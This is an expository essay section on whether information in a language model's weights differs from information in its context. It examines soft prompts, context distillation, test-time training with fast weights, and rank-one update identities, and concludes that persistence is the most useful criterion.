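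## Cases that blur the distinction between weights and context

In an ordinary language model, information in the weights differs from information in the context in where it is stored, how long it lasts and how it got there. Some systems separate these properties, for example by using gradient descent to write part of the context, which raises the question of which property the distinction depends on.

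### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, learned by gradient descent, that is placed in the context before the user's text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned soft prompts for Google's T5 models while keeping all the models' weights frozen. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, whereas those of ordinary tokens come from the embedding table. Training adjusts the soft prompt's vectors to make the right answers in a labelled dataset more probable. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in the model.

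With a soft prompt of 100 trained vectors, the largest T5 did as well on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, as a copy whose weights were all fine-tuned. The labelled examples are no longer needed after training, and the same vectors serve every query for that task. A soft prompt resembles weights in these respects, but if the user leaves the vectors out, the model is exactly what it was before.

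The resemblance to weights also has an algebraic side. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, studied a variant that adds learned key and value vectors to every attention layer. If h is what an attention head would have produced without them, its output becomes

(1 − λ)h + λ Σ_j β_j v_j

where the v_j are the learned values, β_j is the attention to each of them as a proportion of the attention that they receive together, and λ is their share of all the attention. The sum compares the input with fixed keys and adds up fixed values, much as a feed-forward layer does.

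However, the share λ depends on the rest of the context. If every position attracts equal attention, five learned vectors get 25 per cent of it alongside 15 tokens of text, but only 1 per cent alongside 495. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) identifies this dilution as a weakness of the method. The same algebra applies to ordinary text at the start of a prompt, because later tokens can't alter its keys and values in a left-to-right model. So the formula alone isn't enough to classify a soft prompt as weights.

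In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of soft prompts. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, for which the best forecast of heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). They then looked for a prefix that would prepare a network for a coin with a known bias of 0.2. Six ordinary flips with one head give a forecast of 2/8, or 0.25, and another head would move it to 3/9, or 0.33, although the correct forecast is always 0.2. A soft prompt of six learned vectors prepared the network well enough, but no sequence of six flips did.

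When the coin could have either of two biases, 0.2 or 0.8, even a soft prompt of 25 vectors did not produce the best possible predictions, but tuning all the transformer's weights did. According to the theory, evidence in the context narrows the network's estimate towards a single bias, so a prompt can't leave the network with two separate candidates. Although the soft prompt was trained by gradient descent, it could affect predictions only through the network's existing way of using context.

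### Training the weights to replace a prompt

Context distillation goes in the opposite direction, by training the weights to act as if a prompt were present. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the same model plays two parts. The teacher sees the prompt c and the student does not. Training looks for new weights θ_c that minimise

E_x KL( p_θ(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ_c(· | x) )

where x is a query and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose that c is a glossary containing *blick: dax*. Asked to translate *blick*, the teacher might give *dax* a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.001. Training raises the student's figure towards 0.9, and nobody has to supply the right answer.

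The student then retains the information without the glossary. Which queries it can answer depends on the queries used in training, since the loss rewards it only for matching the teacher on those. A student trained to translate *blick* may still be unable to say which word means *dax*, for the reasons behind the reversal curse. A related remedy is to add inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data, as Lampinen and colleagues did. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write its own answers without the context and trains it to bring them closer to what the teacher would have written.

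Distilling a prompt into a model's weights is not fully equivalent to keeping it in context. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original context back can make a distilled model worse, overturning answers that it gets right without the context. If the two forms were interchangeable, restoring the context would be redundant and would not harm the model's answers.

Distillation can also store its result in the context instead of the weights. *Cartridges* (2025) freezes the model's weights and uses gradient descent to train a small set of key and value vectors that stand in for a long document. The training data are invented conversations about the document, and the trained vectors go where the document's own keys and values would have gone. On difficult long-context tests, this matched the performance of having the document in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory.

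Weights can also change without any gradient descent on the new text. *Internalizer* (2026) uses gradient descent to train a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a context and outputs a weight update for a language model. Once trained, the hypernetwork needs only a forward pass to produce the update for a new document. The language model has 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as in earlier work of this kind.

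### Can one gradient step do the work of a prompt?

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried to make a gradient step have the effect of a prompt, whereas von Oswald and others had looked for gradient descent inside a forward pass. The inner loop takes one gradient step on a passage, with the ordinary next-token loss. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the updated model, without the passage, answers a question as the original model does with it. A second version, which trains towards the correct answers instead, gave very similar results.

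The experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. SQuAD asks questions about short passages, and the WikiText task is to continue an article. These are the percentages correct for the version trained on correct answers:

| How the model received the passage | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| One gradient step, no meta-training | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| One gradient step after meta-training | 58.6 | 37.2 |
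| The same, with the step confined to a LoRA adapter | 72.0 | 38.3 |

Meta-training closed 28 per cent of the performance gap between learning from a gradient step and learning from the prompt on SQuAD, and 58 per cent on WikiText. With LoRA, it closed 61 per cent on SQuAD and 66 per cent on WikiText. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA helped because its small updates prevented overfitting. Meta-training also considerably improved performance on reversed facts, though these remained harder than facts in the trained order.

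The gains were fragile. After updates on 16 passages instead of one, the model's accuracy on SQuAD fell from 57.2 to 39.6 per cent, lower than the 42.6 per cent of a model with no meta-training. Models meta-trained on several passages at once did better, but they also lost much of their advantage. Meta-training on WikiText raised accuracy on SQuAD by less than one percentage point. A gradient step can therefore partly replace a prompt, but this small model needed meta-training specific to each kind of text. Zhang and colleagues expect longer meta-training on more varied data to make the ability more general.

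### Weights that change during use

Linear attention, the version without a softmax, already makes it hard to draw a line between weights and context. Its output for a query vector q can take two forms:

Σ_i v_i (k_i·q) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

On the left, the network compares the query with the tokens one by one. On the right, it multiplies the query by a single matrix, which is the sum of the products of each token's value and key. This is the same Hebbian memory that stored France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, except that it is built from the prompt rather than by training. The network can discard the tokens and use the matrix for every later query.

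Researchers call such numbers fast weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with slow weights, which stay fixed during use and determine how the fast ones change. The idea dates from the 1980s, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces linear attention and its successors back to a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber.

Test-time training updates fast weights by gradient descent while the model reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models of up to 3 billion weights whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them. The step changes feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network, each paired with a fixed layer that protects what the model learned in pretraining.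 An outer loop trains the starting weights so that these steps are useful.

At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed the context 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in prediction came from early tokens, including those before the first update, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the fast weights had stored. Better evidence comes from the model with limited attention and no updates, which did worst of all those tested at 128,000 tokens. Adding test-time training made it the best.

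The fast weights kept very little exact detail. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention retrieved it 99 per cent of the time, while the test-time training model retrieved it 6 per cent of the time. The test-time training model apparently found the passkey only when it was within the model's attention window, which covers one sixteenth of the text, or about 6 per cent. At 64,000 tokens the window covers an eighth of the text, and the model succeeded 13 per cent of the time.

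*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added fast weights to an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The fast weights are the second matrix of the model's feed-forward layers, which holds the values when such layers are interpreted as storing facts in key–value form. Each chunk of text adds products of values and keys to this matrix, which is a Hebbian update. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, a model with the same further training but no fast weights scored 74.3 per cent at 64,000 tokens and 74.8 per cent at 128,000. The model with fast weights scored 78.7 and 77.0 per cent.

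The information is stored in the same matrix as the model's permanent knowledge, but only until a new document begins, when the system resets the matrix to its pretrained state. Until then, any later query in the same document can use the information, even after its tokens have left the attention window.

### A context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that even an ordinary prompt has the same effect as a change to the weights. Suppose that the attention output at some position is a without the context and a + d with it. The next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, so the context changes the result from Wa to

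W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same result without the context, we need to add a matrix M to W such that Ma = Wd. One that works, provided a is not zero, is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

because multiplying it by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa)/|a|², and aᵀa is |a|². The next layer therefore acts on a as if its weights were W + (Wd)aᵀ/|a|². The added matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here Wd. Any other solution differs from M by a matrix N with Na = 0. The rows of N are at right angles to a while those of M are multiples of a, so adding N can only increase the sum of the squared entries. M is therefore the smallest change that works.

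For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and let a = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0). With the context, the layer computes W(3, 1) = (3, 5). Since Wd = (2, 2) and |a|² = 2, every entry of the update M is 1. The new matrix has rows (2, 1) and (2, 3), and multiplying it by (1, 1) also gives (3, 5).

In a full transformer, part of the attention output bypasses the feed-forward layer, so an exact match also requires adding d to a bias. Dherin and colleagues proved the result for a whole stack of layers and checked it in a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also extends an earlier form of the identity to every block and to other token positions.

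The update is correct for only one query, so it does not show that a prompt fine-tunes the model. Suppose a second query gives a = (1, 0) without the context, and the same context adds d = (0, 1). The correct output is W(1, 1) = (1, 3), but the matrix from the first query gives (2, 2). The second query needs its own update, whose rows are (0, 0) and (2, 0). Each generated token also has its own a and d, so the update must be recomputed every time. Finding d requires running attention over the context again, so no stored update can replace the prompt.

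Dherin and colleagues say that the transformer never carries out this update, which is only equivalent to what it does. They also write the updates for successive context tokens as steps of gradient descent, but note that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way with a suitable loss. The identity holds for prompts without examples and for untrained networks, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything. The paper's better evidence is that, in a transformer trained on linear regression, the updates pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning.

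They also tried to combine the many updates into one that could be stored. For a one-layer transformer, they used least squares to find the single matrix that best reproduced the context's effect on up to 100 sample queries. As the number of samples grew, the matrix worked better on new queries. This is a stored weight change, but it only approximates the context's effect, and finding it required a separate calculation that the forward pass doesn't perform. With linear attention, by contrast, the matrix of summed products is exact and is the same for every query.

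### Location, persistence or the way of writing?

The cases combine the properties of weights and context in different ways:

| Case | What remains without the context | Queries served | What writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a prompt | nothing | all, while the text is there | a forward pass |
| Soft prompt | nothing, unless someone supplies the vectors again | all for its task | gradient descent |
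| Distilled prompt | a lasting weight change | those similar to the training queries | gradient descent |
| Fast weights | a weight change until the reset | later ones in the same sequence | an update rule during use |
| Rank-one update | nothing | one, at one position | nothing; it is only an equivalent description |

How information is written can't distinguish weights from context, because soft prompts sit in the context but are learned by gradient descent, and a hypernetwork can generate weights in a forward pass. Where the information is stored is little better as a criterion, because Feng's fast weights share a matrix with pretrained facts but disappear when the document changes. An answer that draws on these fast weights does not meet the test for the in-weights strategy, since a different context would have produced different fast weights and perhaps a different answer.

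Persistence fits these cases best, if it means that the information still affects the model's output when nobody supplies it again. Earlier experiments measured this when they tested for in-weights learning by removing the useful context. Persistence also matters in practice, because a distilled prompt affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, while a soft prompt affects only those whose context includes it, even though gradient descent produced both.

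But persistence comes in degrees, which is the strongest argument for treating the distinction between weights and context as one of degree. An engineer could change only how often the matrix in Feng's system resets, whether after every document, after every conversation, once a year or never. The system would go from reading a context to undergoing continual fine-tuning, with no particular interval marking the change. Engineers face this choice in practice. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot that learned from its own video stream during use and improved much more when its weights did not reset.

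A defender of a sharp distinction could reply that weights and context differ in more than duration. Full attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, so a query can pick out whichever detail is relevant. A weight update has to compress the text before the question is known. This would explain the lost passkeys, and probably some of the gap between prompting and gradient steps in Zhang's experiments. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a drawback of relying on context, which a model has to receive again for every query.

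The reply points to a real difference, but compression is also a matter of degree. Linear attention compresses a prompt as the model reads it, and a Cartridge keeps a document in the context at a fraction of its original size. In a standard transformer with fixed weights and full attention, weights and context differ almost as much as they can in both duration and compression. The weights outlast every prompt and hold a heavily compressed record of the training text, while the context is temporary and keeps every token separately accessible. The two names cause little confusion for such a model. For a model that updates its weights as it reads, it is more informative to state how long each update lasts and which queries it can help answer.
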